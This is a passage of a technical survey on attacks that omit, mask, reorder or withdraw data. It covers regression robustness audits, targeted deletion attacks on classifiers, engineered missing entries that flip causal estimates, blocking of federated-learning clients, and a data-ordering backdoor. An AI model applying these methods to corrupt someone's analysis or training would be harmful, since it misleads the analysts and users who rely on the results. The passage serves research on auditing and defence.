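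A common remedy is to delete the most influential record, refit the model, recompute all the influences and repeat. This greedy method would solve the example with two copies, but it can fail when a large group matters jointly and none of its members matters much alone. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, found such a case in a standard data set on house prices in 506 districts of Greater Boston. They estimated how zoning for large plots affects prices, controlling for crime. The greedy method had to delete 90% of the districts to remove the effect, but deleting 27% was enough. Those 27% were the only districts with any such zoning, so the effect could not be estimated without them.

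The approximation can be wrong for more complicated models even when the share of deleted records is small. Broderick and colleagues combined seven loan trials in one model and tried, by deleting records, to lower its estimate of how much the effect on losses varied between countries. The approximation predicted that deleting 0.5% of the records would reduce the logarithm of this estimate from −2.3 to −4.1. After the deletion, the logarithm instead rose to −0.2. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) looks for more such failures in data that nobody has arranged to defeat the audit.

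### Proving that no small set exists

These failures matter most when an analyst uses the audit to defend a result. The audit can find a set of records whose removal overturns a conclusion, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, describe two published studies that overlooked this. A study of imprisonment in the American South reported that at least 19% of its 504 records would have to be removed to change its result, but Freund and Hopkins found a set of 28, or less than 6%. They also found a set of 2.8% for a study of whether dictatorships exaggerate their economic growth, which had reported 5%.

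When Freund and Hopkins ran the same kind of audit on the first study with their own software, they found a set of 33, so the approximation wasn't the main cause of the difference. They suspect that numerical errors in the earlier software caused most of it.

For a simple comparison between a treated and an untreated group, the exact number of deletions needed to change the result is easy to compute. If the treated group has the higher average, the deletions that shrink the gap most are always the treated people with the highest outcomes and the untreated people with the lowest. For k deletions, the computer only has to try each way of dividing k between the groups. Freund and Hopkins solved all seven loan trials this way. The approximate audit had found the smallest set in five of them and a set one record too large in the other two. A similar method showed that deleting 10 of 384 restaurants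 would reverse the sign of the result in a famous study of minimum wages and fast-food employment.

Control variables make the problem much harder. Moitra and Rohatgi proved, under a standard assumption about computation, that an exact method's worst-case running time grows at least as fast as the number of records raised to a power proportional to the number of variables. They therefore computed upper and lower bounds, and allowed the attacker to remove fractions of records. In 116 of 156 two-variable regressions on the Boston data, the bounds were within a factor of two of each other. Some conclusions would have survived the loss of more than half the districts.

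In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) extended such proofs to regressions with hundreds of variables. They divided the effect of deleting k records into two parts. The first-order part can't exceed the sum of the k largest influences. The remainder arises because deletions also change the curvature H, and Rubinstein and Hopkins calculated a limit on this remainder that holds for every set of k records. If the two limits add up to less than the change needed to flip the sign, deleting any k records can't flip it. Small categories need a separate calculation, since deleting every record in a category leaves that category's effect undefined.

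| Regression | Records | Smallest set found | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers, neighbours, first period | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, neighbours, second period | 3,769 | 21 | 17 |
| Cash transfers, poor households, second period | 9,489 | 314 | 126 |
| Growth figures from dictatorships | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Medicaid on not being in poor health | 23,361 | 149 | 40 |

Each proof took less than ten minutes on one processor core. Some counts differ slightly from those of Broderick and colleagues, presumably because the two teams prepared the data differently. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) also reports sets of 5 and 21 for the neighbours, using the greedy method.

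The proofs make the estimates for poor households more credible, because an attacker would have to withhold at least 1.1% of the records to reverse the sign in any of the three periods. They also show that removing a dozen people can't change the Medicaid result, though the number needed is only known to lie between 40 and 149. The proofs cover one coefficient in one table and don't extend to a classifier's predictions.

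### Deleting records to misclassify one example

An attacker can also delete training records to change a classifier's answer for one chosen example. Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021) tested this on a range of models in *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*. The same four researchers published a first version in 2020, *Learner-Independent Targeted Data Omission Attacks*, which covered only two-class problems and attackers who knew the model. In the 2021 paper, they describe that version as possibly the only earlier attack that relied on omission alone.

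The attacker picks a test example and a wrong class, then chooses up to k training records to delete. Barash and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them:

- The nearest-neighbour method deletes the k records closest to the target that don't belong to the wrong class. It usually needs no knowledge of the model.
- The greedy method retrains the model without each record in turn, deletes the one whose absence lowers the probability of the correct class most, and repeats this k times. With 400 records and 20 deletions, it has to train 7,810 models.
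- The genetic method starts with two random sets of k records, mixes them, replaces a few records at random, and keeps the two sets that work best for the next round.

They capped k, the number of deleted records, at the square root of the number of training records. For the handwritten digits, they trained on 200 images of each of two digits and deleted 20 images, or 5%. For CIFAR-10, they used 250 photos from each of the ten classes, so the cap was 50 photos, or 2%. The other data sets were 400 artificial points in two classes and 50,000 film reviews. The table gives some of the best success rates, mostly from the genetic method when the attacker knew the model and from the nearest-neighbour method otherwise.

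| Data and model | Attacker knows the model | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits, small neural network | 100% | 45% |
| Film reviews, neural network | 80% | not reported |
| Artificial points, support vector machine | 87% | 48% |
| Artificial points, decision tree | 85% | 90% |
| Artificial points, naive Bayes | 58% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | not tested | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | not tested | 14% |

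Overall accuracy barely changed in any experiment. Most of the deleted records come from one small region around the target, so the model still has plenty of examples everywhere else.

The results for small tables are strong, but 20 deletions can remove a tenth of the images of the target's true digit, and the attacker chooses the most useful tenth. The CIFAR-10 success rates are much lower. They exceed the 8.5% average of earlier poisoning attacks on two of the same networks, but a model trained on only 2,500 photos makes many mistakes without any attack. To judge a success rate of 14%, we would need to know how often deleting 50 random photos changes the answer. The film-review result is more impressive because the attacker could delete at most 223 of 50,000 reviews, and the model had classified each target correctly before the attack.

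Barash and colleagues also proved a theorem about why such attacks work. Suppose a learner's error is guaranteed, with high probability, to stay below some level r on whatever distribution it trains on. The attacker draws a ball around the target and removes every record of the true class inside it. If records of the wrong class inside the ball make up more than a share γ of the data, and records of the true class inside it make up less than γ′, then

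- the learner gives the wrong class to points in the ball that make up at least γ − r of the data
- its overall error stays below r + γ′

With r = 1%, γ = 5% and γ′ = 0.5%, the learner assigns the wrong class to at least 4% of the data, all inside the ball, while its overall error stays below 1.5%. A good learner is vulnerable because it fits the remaining data well. The theorem covers the ball as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that the learner misclassifies the target itself. It also requires many records of the wrong class near the target, so it applies better to an ambiguous digit than to a clear one. The proof shifts probability from one class to the other within the ball, and deleting records from a finite table only approximates this shift.

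### From a fragile result to a real attacker

An attacker can use the same tools as an auditor. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes a method that handles millions of records on a single processor thread, and warns that someone could use it to choose which records to withhold. The attacker would still need to see nearly the whole table, guess which model the analyst will fit, and control the influential records. The 155 people whose answers determine the sign of a Medicaid estimate may be scattered across the state. A hospital that supplies 5% of a pooled data set may hold only a few of the most influential records, in which case an audit of the full table overstates how much that hospital could change the result.

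*Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) limits the number of added records to what each source could plausibly supply. An audit of deletions could similarly search only for sets of records that a single supplier could withhold. The paper also stresses that such an audit measures vulnerability and is not "a forensic test of whether poisoning has already occurred". A result can depend on a few records because somebody tampered with the data, because the effect is small compared with the noise, or because the effect exists only in a small group. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) notes that existing methods measure how much a result changes but give little guidance on how to interpret the change.

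A reassuring audit also does not rule out an attack that has already happened, because the analyst can only audit the records that arrived. In the example with 1,000 values, suppose the attacker deletes the 50 largest instead of the 21 largest. The mean of the remaining 950 is about −0.06. An analyst who audits this table will find that about 25 further deletions, or 2.6%, would make the mean positive again. By this measure, the false result looks slightly more robust than the true one, which 21 deletions, or 2.1%, were enough to reverse.

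## How can hiding single entries in a table mislead an analyst?

Six records with two columns are enough to show how masking single entries can change a result.

| Record | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 |

Both columns average zero, so the slope of the line that predicts y from x is the sum of x × y divided by the sum of x². The values of x and y match in four records and differ in two, so the slope is (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3.

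Now the attacker hides x in records 5 and 6. Complete-case analysis drops both records, leaving two that match and two that differ, so the slope is 0. Mean imputation fills both gaps with the average of the visible x values, which is 0. The two records then add nothing to either sum, so the slope is 0 again.

More careful methods do no better here. Regression imputation predicts the missing x from y, but x and y are unrelated in the four complete records, so it also fills in 0. MICE adds random noise to that prediction, and since the noise is unrelated to y, the slope is still 0 on average.

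Hiding two random values would not have this effect. Averaged over all 15 ways to hide two of the six x values, the complete-case slope is 1/3, the same as in the full table. A larger table doesn't protect the analyst. With 600 records in the same proportions, the slope of 1/3 is 8.6 standard errors from zero, but hiding x in 200 well-chosen records still brings it to exactly 0.

### Erasing a cause

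The first attack of this kind, which Koyuncu and colleagues published in 2023, targets causal structure learning, where an analyst tries to learn which variables influence which others. The analyst usually uses a structural causal model, which describes each variable as a function of its direct causes plus random noise. The model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. If a factory's emissions cause asthma, for example, the graph has an arrow from emissions to asthma. A factory that supplies the emissions data might want the analyst's graph to omit that arrow.

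The modeller uses maximum likelihood and assumes the data are missing at random (MAR). The supplier, wary of an auditor, aims for the model closest to the truth that lacks the arrow. With only two columns, x and y, that model keeps each column's true distribution but treats the two as independent.

To get the modeller to that model, the supplier can use rejection sampling, a standard way of turning draws from one distribution into draws from another by discarding some of them. Let t(x, y) be the true probability of a record and a(x, y) its probability under the attacker's model, and let k be the largest value that a/t takes for any record. The supplier always shows y, and shows x with probability

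a(x, y) / (k × t(x, y))

A share t(x, y) of all records has the values x and y, so the share that has these values and stays complete is a(x, y)/k. The complete records therefore follow the attacker's model exactly, and they make up 1/k of the table. For the six records above, k is 3/2:

| Values of x and y | True probability | Attacker's model | a/t | Chance of showing x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
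| Both −1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 and −1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 3/2 | 1 |
| −1 and 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 3/2 | 1 |

The rule hides x in half of the matching records and in none of the others, as in the example.

Maximum likelihood also uses the incomplete records, which still show y. Their y values don't reveal the attack, because they are distributed as the attacker's model predicts. That model has the true distribution of y, and the complete records make up the same fraction, 1/k, of the records at each y value, so the incomplete records also have the true distribution of y.

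For a large table, the average log-likelihood of any model f that the modeller might fit is then

(1/k) × Eₐ[log f(x, y)] + (1 − 1/k) × Eₐ[log f(y)]

where Eₐ is an average over data drawn from the attacker's model. An average of this kind is highest when f is the distribution that the data came from. Both terms are therefore highest at the attacker's model, and a modeller who follows the textbook procedure will choose it. Collecting more records under the same masking rule only brings the fit closer to the false model. *Variable selection and manipulation with missing data* (2024), a doctoral dissertation that covers this attack and its successor, states the general result: by hiding some columns in some records, an attacker can make a corrupted causal model the optimal one as the table grows.

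Concealing a strong relationship this way requires hiding many entries. In two-valued data like the example, the share of x entries that the supplier has to hide equals the correlation between x and y. The supplier would have to hide a tenth of the column to conceal a correlation of 0.1 and nine-tenths to conceal a correlation of 0.9.

The method fails for normally distributed columns because the ratio a/t has no largest value. If x and y are positively correlated, a record with a very high x and a very low y is far more likely under the attacker's model than in reality, and the ratio grows without limit as the values get more extreme. The supplier could use the largest ratio among the records in the table, but then a single odd record would force it to hide nearly all the others.

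The 2023 attack therefore has a second version for normally distributed data, which learns a masking rule from the sample. A small neural network of the same kind as in the 2024 attack sets the masking probabilities. The attacker simulates the modeller's maximum-likelihood fit, measures how far the result is from the desired model and adjusts the network. The complete records no longer have to look like draws from the attacker's model, as long as the fit to the whole table is close to that model.

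### Algorithms that test for independence

Koyuncu and colleagues found that the 2023 attack could mislead popular structure-learning algorithms on both real and synthetic data. The derivation above assumes that the modeller looks for the most likely model, but not every algorithm does this.

The PC algorithm instead starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link when the two variables appear independent in a statistical test, possibly after accounting for other variables. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Missing Data* (2019) warns that gaps can change which variables look independent. Its method represents the causes of the gaps in a separate graph and tries to recover the relationships in the complete data, including in some cases where the gaps are MNAR.

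The rejection-sampling version of the attack should also work against a test that uses only complete records, because those records follow the attacker's model exactly. The learned version might not, because it manipulates a maximum-likelihood fit, which combines complete and incomplete records. A test on the complete records alone could still find the link. An attacker who knew the modeller would use such tests could presumably target them instead.

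### Turning a mask into a weight

The learned version of the 2023 attack assumes that all columns are jointly normal, which rules out yes-or-no outcomes, categories and quantities that are always positive. Koyuncu and colleagues developed a more general attack that works on any model trained by minimising a smooth average loss. They first released the paper in 2024 as *Exploiting the Data Gap*, then published a revised version under a new title at the AAAI conference in 2026.

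As described earlier, the attacker replaces the all-or-nothing mask with a probability that each record stays complete, and under complete-case analysis this probability acts as a weight on the record. The six-record example shows why this makes the search easier. Give each matching record a probability w of staying complete, and leave the other two records alone. In a large table with these proportions, the complete-case slope is

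(4w − 2) / (4w + 2)

With w = 1, the slope is 1/3. It falls to 0.2 at w = 0.75, 0 at w = 0.5, and −1/3 at w = 0.25. The attacker can change w in small steps and observe how the slope changes.

Imputation needs one more step. A record whose x is visible with probability v enters the modeller's average loss twice, once with its true value and weight v, and once with the filled-in value and weight 1 − v. The filled-in value also depends on the attacker's choices. For mean imputation it is approximately

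(v₁x₁ + … + v_N x_N) / (v₁ + … + v_N)

For regression imputation, the imputed value comes from a regression in which each record has weight v. Both formulas change smoothly with the probabilities, so the attacker can include them in the bilevel problem and use the gradient derived earlier.

Training the network that sets the probabilities took Koyuncu and colleagues less than 30 minutes in every case, on an ordinary desktop processor.

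### Making an important variable look irrelevant

In the first set of experiments, the attacker wanted to make one variable in a regression statistically insignificant. Koyuncu and colleagues picked a highly significant variable in each of four public data sets and let the attacker hide entries only in that column. The attacker's target was the same regression fitted without that variable. This is the best-fitting model in which the variable has no effect, so predictions lose as little accuracy as possible.

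The attacks needed to hide different shares of the column, depending on how the modeller handled gaps.

| Outcome and targeted variable | Attack on mean imputation | Attack on complete-case analysis | Attack on regression imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in California, median income | 18.1% | 40.2% | 41.1% |
| Wine quality, alcohol | 5.5% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| Credit risk, instalment rate | 4.5% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
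| Diabetes progression, sex | – | 12.5% | – |

Eight of the ten attacks stayed between 4.5% and 18.1%. The two exceptions tried to hide the very strong effect of income on house prices. The economic studies in the previous section lost their significance after far fewer deletions, but their effects were much smaller relative to the noise.

Mean imputation was the easiest method to attack wherever the comparison was possible. In a regression on a single column, it can't be easier to attack than complete-case analysis, because a value filled in at the mean doesn't affect the slope and the two methods always give the same one. With several columns, mean imputation keeps the rest of the record. The regression then has to fit that record's outcome using the other columns without the hidden value, which may move the fit towards the attacker's model.

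Koyuncu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the variable's p-value, averaged over 20 random masks, rose above 0.05. The p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the variable had no effect. Every attack succeeded when the modeller used the method the attack was designed for. When the researchers hid the same share of entries at random, no average p-value rose above 0.004.

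A high p-value alone doesn't show that a variable has no effect, because the data may be too noisy to tell. In the housing data, though, the estimate itself moved to the attacker's target. The coefficient of income was 0.45 in the full data, 0.35 after random masking and 0.00 after the attack on mean imputation. Other coefficients moved too. The coefficient of rooms per home went from −0.12 in the full data to 0.35 after the attack, even though the attacker hid nothing in that column. An analyst would therefore conclude that more rooms go with higher prices when income and the other variables are held fixed, whereas in the full data they go with slightly lower prices.

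### How much accuracy gives away

An auditor with complete records could have noticed that the housing model's squared error on held-out homes, as a share of the variation in prices, rose from 0.42 to 0.59. Income is a good predictor of house prices, so no model that ignores it can predict them equally well.

The other attacks hardly affected accuracy. For wine, the model trained on all the data classified 72.4% of held-out wines correctly, compared with 72.1% for the model under the mean-imputation attack. For credit risk, accuracy fell from 80% to 78%, but the test set had only 100 applicants, so the difference is two people.

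A variable can be highly significant and still add little to predictions when the other columns carry similar information. An accuracy check is therefore unlikely to catch an attacker who hides such a variable. This applies to many scientific questions, where the effect of interest is real but small.

### When the attacker guesses the wrong method

The attack on mean imputation transferred poorly to the other methods, making the variable insignificant only in the credit data. The attack on complete-case analysis transferred much better. The table gives the average p-values from Koyuncu and colleagues. A value above 0.05 means the attack succeeded.

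| Modeller's method | House prices | Wine quality | Credit risk | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-case analysis | 0.099 | 0.641 | 0.789 | 0.830 |
| Mean imputation | 0.749 | 0.543 | 0.731 | – |
| Regression imputation | below 0.001 | 0.590 | 0.782 | – |
| MICE | below 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.698 | 0.609 |

An attacker who doesn't know the modeller's method would therefore do best to prepare for complete-case analysis, although this requires hiding more entries. Judging from the six-record example, the likely reason is that a method that learns from the complete records how to fill the gaps can't restore a relationship between x and y if those records show none. An attack on mean imputation can leave the relationship visible in the complete records, and then regression imputation and MICE can recover it.

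MICE was the most robust method. With it, the targeted variable stayed significant under every attack in the housing and wine data, but lost its significance in the credit and diabetes data. The method's coefficient estimates were less robust than its significance tests. Koyuncu and colleagues measured the total difference between the fitted coefficients and the attacker's target, relative to the size of the target coefficients. With MICE, this distance was 1.16 after random masking and 0.27 after the complete-case attack in the housing data, and 0.68 and 0.20 in the wine data. The attack moved the model most of the way to the target in both datasets, even though the targeted variable was still statistically significant.

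Analysts usually use MICE to produce several completed tables and combine the results, but these experiments used only one completed table per mask. Koyuncu and colleagues note that combining several could weaken the attacks. Combining them would make the estimates more stable, but it would also widen the margin of error, which would make a variable look less significant. Without a test, it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

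### Reversing a treatment effect

When Koyuncu and colleagues revised the paper, they added a second set of experiments in which the attacker aimed to reverse a treatment effect and make it several times larger, rather than only erase it.

Koyuncu and colleagues used the Twins data set, which contains 11,400 pairs of twins who each weighed under 2 kilograms at birth. The "treatment" is being the heavier twin, and the outcome is death in infancy. The death rate was 17.69% among the lighter twins and 16.08% among the heavier ones, so the average treatment effect is −1.61 percentage points. To imitate an ordinary study, in which nobody sees both outcomes, they kept one randomly chosen twin from each pair. They used half of these records to fit the models.

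The attacker could hide entries in only two of the 30 background variables, the length of the pregnancy and the mother's weight gain, and could not tamper with the treatment or the outcome. The attacker wanted the estimated effect to be +10 points, which would mean that heavier babies are much more likely to die.

Hiding background variables can do this because analysts use them to make the two groups comparable. In a linear model with one background variable,

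estimated effect = difference in death rates − b × difference in average length of pregnancy

where both differences are heavier minus lighter twins, and b is the change in the death rate for each extra week. Masking doesn't change the first term, which stays near −1.6. But the attacker can hide short pregnancies among the heavier twins and long ones among the lighter twins. Mean imputation replaces both with the average, so the heavier twins now appear to come from longer pregnancies and should have had a lower death rate. They didn't, and the model attributes the unexplained deaths to being heavier. If b were −5 points, an apparent gap of 2.3 weeks would be enough to turn −1.6 into +10. The actual attack searched for its own pattern of gaps, using a logistic regression as a stand-in for the modeller's method.

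Koyuncu and colleagues then tried the resulting masks on four ways of estimating the effect:

- The linear estimator uses one model, with the treatment as an extra column.
- T-Net trains a separate neural network for each treatment group.
- TARNet also uses neural networks, but the groups share the first layers.
- A causal forest averages many decision trees.

They also varied the share of records the attacker controlled. The table shows the effect estimated with mean imputation, in percentage points and averaged over five trials. The true value is −1.61.

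| Estimator | 100% of records | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.86 | 10.1 | 6.29 | 2.26 |
| TARNet | 10.52 | 8.49 | 7.26 | 1.62 |
| T-Net | 10.42 | 7.44 | 3.67 | −1.5 |
| Causal forest | 7.65 | 3.32 | 3.01 | 1.54 |

An attacker who had access to every record but planned only for logistic regression came within about half a point of the target for three of the four estimators. This required hiding just 7.2% of the entries in the two columns. The attack still inflated the effect when MICE replaced mean imputation, and when the causal forest used a technique that handles gaps directly.

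Random gaps had little effect on the linear estimator and the causal forest, whose estimates stayed between −1.65 and −1.25. The estimates again stayed near the truth when Koyuncu and colleagues used an ordinary MNAR rule, in which the chance of a gap depends on the hidden value through a simple formula. MNAR gaps alone therefore don't explain the result, which requires the attacker to choose gaps for their effect on the estimate.

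### Controlling only part of the table

A supplier who provides a quarter of the records is more realistic than one who controls them all. Three of the four estimates still had the wrong sign in that case, though they were far from the target of 10 points.

T-Net is the exception, with an estimate of −1.5 that is almost exactly right. This is weak evidence that T-Net resists the attack. With the same amount of random masking, its estimate was −3.98, so the attack may have raised it by about 2.5 points and brought it close to the truth by coincidence. T-Net's estimates under random masking ranged from −4.7 to −1.72 across the four levels of access, which suggests that the method is unstable on these data even without the attack.

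Partial control also makes the attack easier to detect. With access to 25% of the records, the attacker hid 12.5% of all entries in the two columns. These gaps were all in the attacker's own records, so half of that supplier's entries in the two columns were blank, while the other suppliers' entries were complete. With 50% access, 49% of the attacker's entries in these columns were blank. A modeller who looks only at the pooled table would see a modest number of gaps, but counting them by supplier would show a very uneven pattern. An attacker could avoid this by hiding fewer entries, presumably with a smaller effect on the estimate.

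The Twins data allow another check that many real studies lack. If chance alone decided which twin of each pair stayed in the table, the simple difference in death rates is a fair estimate of the effect, and masking background variables can't change that difference. With about 5,700 records, the difference would have a standard error of roughly one point, so an adjusted estimate of +10 would clearly look wrong. In most observational studies, the groups differ from the start, and analysts expect adjustment to change the estimate.

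### What the attacker needs

In the transfer results, one attack often worked against several methods of handling gaps, so the attacker may not need to know which one the modeller uses. But the results for MICE come from attacks that Koyuncu and colleagues designed for simpler methods, so an attack designed for MICE might do better.

The attacker also needs to see the outcome. In the significance experiments, the neural network that set the masking probabilities received every column, including the one the modeller wanted to predict. Access to the outcome matters most under complete-case analysis. If the chance of a gap depends only on the predictors, the relationship between predictors and outcome is the same in the complete records as in the full table, and a correctly specified regression will still estimate it correctly. A laboratory that supplies blood tests but never learns which patients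 recovered would therefore have much less power over such an analysis than a hospital that has both the test results and the outcomes.

The experiments are also small. The attacker masked one column in the significance tests and two in the Twins study, because each extra column doubles the number of gap patterns the attack has to consider. Koyuncu and colleagues found two columns enough for their aims, but each aim concerned a single number, such as a coefficient or a treatment effect. They tested only tables and left images and deep networks to future work.

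Nobody has publicly documented a real attack of this kind. *Variable selection and manipulation with missing data* calls engineered gaps a likely threat because modellers increasingly assemble data from many sources, some of them untrusted. This is a reason to expect that attackers have an opportunity, but not evidence that anyone has used it. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because engineered gaps can look just like ordinary ones.

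## What happens if training data is dropped, reordered or withdrawn while a model learns?

The omission attacks described so far take place before training begins, but attackers can also interfere during training and sometimes after it. Devices send contributions over a network, software feeds records to the model in some order, and people ask the modeller to delete their data. An attacker can exploit each of these steps without forging data, although the best-known attacks through deletion requests also use altered records.

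### Blocking devices in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a few randomly chosen devices, called clients. Each client trains the model a little further on its own data and returns only the change in the parameters. The server averages these changes and updates the model.

If only a few clients hold data about some group, the model's accuracy for that group depends on those clients. In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who blocks such clients' updates from a position on the network, such as a compromised router. They suggest that a government could do this to keep a word-prediction model from learning a minority language.

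The attacker first has to find the clients that hold the target group's data. Encryption hides the content of the updates but not who sends them, and the attacker can obtain each new version of the model by joining as an ordinary client. After every round, the attacker tests the new model on examples from the target group and credits any improvement to all the clients that took part. Over many rounds, the clients with the highest average credit are likely to be the ones with the group's data.

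In the experiments, the target group was one class of images or texts, and 15 clients held examples of it. There were 100 clients for the digits and 60 for the other two data sets, and the server picked ten per round. The attacker watched 30 rounds and then started blocking. The table shows the final accuracy on the target class when updates were encrypted.

| Data | No attack | 15 random clients blocked | 5 chosen clients blocked | 10 chosen | 15 chosen |
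|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 80% | 82% | 78% | 76% | 71% |
| Clothing images | 55% | 50% | 38% | 13% | 1% |
| Encyclopedia texts | 53% | 45% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy fell less on the digits because the attacker often blocked the wrong clients. After 30 rounds, about five of the 15 clients on the attacker's list were the right ones for the digits, compared with nine for the clothing and ten for the texts. An attacker who knew all 15 right clients from the start could reduce accuracy on the target digit to zero as well.

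Overall accuracy fell by only about 1% on average. An attacker who could see only 20 of the 60 clients still cut accuracy on the clothing class by about 44% of its original value.

As a defence, Severi and colleagues had the server run the same search for helpful clients and double their chance of being selected. In a longer test on the texts, blocking five clients lowered accuracy on the target class from 54% to 12%, and the defence raised it to 84%. The server had an advantage because it could see each client's update, while the attacker saw only their combined effect. Even when individual updates were hidden from the server too, as some systems do to protect privacy, accuracy with the defence still reached 81%. If the attacker also sent false updates, the defence failed unless the server capped the size of each update.

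Accuracy ended up higher than before the attack because the class already had too little influence on the model, and the defence corrected that too. The defence needs some helpful clients that the attacker hasn't blocked. In the test on texts, ten of the 15 were still available. If an attacker cuts off a whole region, the server has no helpful clients left to select more often and would have to recruit new ones from the same group. The server also needs its own examples from the group, so it has to guess in advance which group an attacker might target.

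*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes a version of the attack where malicious clients drop out at critical stages of training, which requires no control of the network. The survey recommends tracking which clients drop out and when, and giving the remaining clients more weight, but warns that fairness is hard to guarantee if many leave. *Byzantine-Robust Sparse Regression with Missing Covariates* (Wu, Liang and Shi, 2026) also combines missing data with dishonest devices, but the gaps in the data are random and the devices send false reports.

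### Why the order of the data matters

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which divides the data into small batches. After each batch, it adjusts the parameters by the learning rate, η, times the slope of the loss on that batch. Random order keeps the batches representative of the whole dataset on average.

Without random order, the sequence of the data can skew what a model learns, as the earlier example of a model that guesses a single number shows. Suppose the guess θ starts at 5.5, the loss is half the squared distance, and η is 0.1, so each step moves θ a tenth of the way towards the number in the batch. If the model trains on 10 and then 1, θ rises to 5.95 and falls to 5.455. If it trains on 1 first, θ falls to 5.05 and rises to 5.545.

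The results differ because the first step changes the point at which the software measures the second slope. For any two batches,

new θ ≈ θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η² × h₂ × g₁

where g₁ and g₂ are the slopes at the starting point and h₂ is the curvature of the loss on the second batch. Swapping the batches leaves the first two terms unchanged but turns the last one into η² × h₁ × g₂. In the example, the slopes are −4.5 and 4.5 and the curvature is 1, so the last term is −0.045 in one order and +0.045 in the other.

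One swap makes little difference, but every pair of batches contributes a term like this. These terms largely cancel when the order is random, but can add up when it is sorted. One pass through the numbers 1 to 10 in ascending order takes θ from 5.5 to 6.06, and descending order takes it to 4.94. If the attacker repeats the ascending order in every epoch, the value of θ at the end of each pass settles at 6.35.

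Many training methods also use momentum, a running average of recent slopes. Sweeney (2026) proved in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* that the effect of order can then be proportional to the step size η instead of η², which makes it larger when steps are small. When training stops, the latest slopes have had only part of their effect. With a common momentum setting, the last of 16 batches has had 10% of its eventual effect, and the first has had 81%.

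### Attacks that only reorder clean data

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the software or storage that feeds data to the model. During the first epoch, the attacker doesn't interfere, but trains a small substitute model on the same data. After that, the attacker sorts the data by how badly the substitute predicts it (its loss). One version of the attack reorders whole batches. The other sorts individual records, so that each batch contains records with similar losses. The table gives test accuracy for four ways of sorting.

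| Data | Normal training | Whole batches reordered | Records sorted into new batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos, 10 classes | 90.5% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 photos, 100 classes | 75.6% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| News articles | 90.9% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

The table understates the damage because its figures come from each model's best epoch. For the photo models trained on sorted records, that was the first epoch, before the attack started. Afterwards, almost all of these models did little better than guessing.

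Reordering whole batches is a weaker threat than the table suggests. It worked when the software formed the batches once and reused them. When Shumailov and colleagues redrew the batches every epoch, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 89% and 90%. Even with redrawing, an attacker who sorted individual records held accuracy to between 11% and 35%.

They also planted a backdoor using only clean photos with correct labels. The attacker works out how a batch of photos with the trigger would change the model's parameters, then searches for a batch of clean photos that would change them in nearly the same way. With a large, flag-like trigger and full access to the model, 91% of photos with the trigger ended up in the attacker's chosen class, compared with 11% in normal training. When the attacker had only a substitute model, the figure was 56%. With a trigger made of white lines, the figures were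 34% with full access and 18% with a substitute model. This attack repeats some records and leaves out others, so it combines reordering with omission.

Later studies confirm that order can matter, but they don't show an attacker ruining a large model this way. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, put 100 chosen images at the front of a training set of 60,000 handwritten digits. In a single run, accuracy after five epochs was 95.0% instead of 95.9%. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained a small model to do arithmetic with remainders. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% accuracy, while ordinary shuffling reached 0.3%. An order designed to be harmful prevented learning, but shuffling had failed too, so this is weak evidence that an attacker could spoil a run that would otherwise succeed.

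The evidence on language models concerns ordinary variation in data order, not attacks. When Sweeney reshuffled the fine-tuning data for a billion-parameter model, the loss typically varied by a few thousandths or less. That was still enough to reverse a close comparison between two mixes of training data in 17% to 44% of cases. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orders based on linguistic features and found that differences in training stability narrowed in larger models. An attacker might find worse orders by searching for them. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to predict the effect of an order without retraining, which would reduce the computation needed for such a search.

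Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. For example, developers could generate the order from a secret random seed and check that the records reach the model in that order.

### Poison that waits for a deletion request

Machine unlearning means removing a record's effect from a model after training. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and similar laws elsewhere let people have their data deleted. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) cites official guidance suggesting that the duty to delete may extend to models trained on the data. The surest method is to delete the record and retrain from scratch. This takes a lot of computation for large models, so researchers have developed faster approximations. With either method, an outsider can change a finished model by sending a deletion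 request. Users can coordinate these requests as a protest, and an attacker can plan them before training begins.

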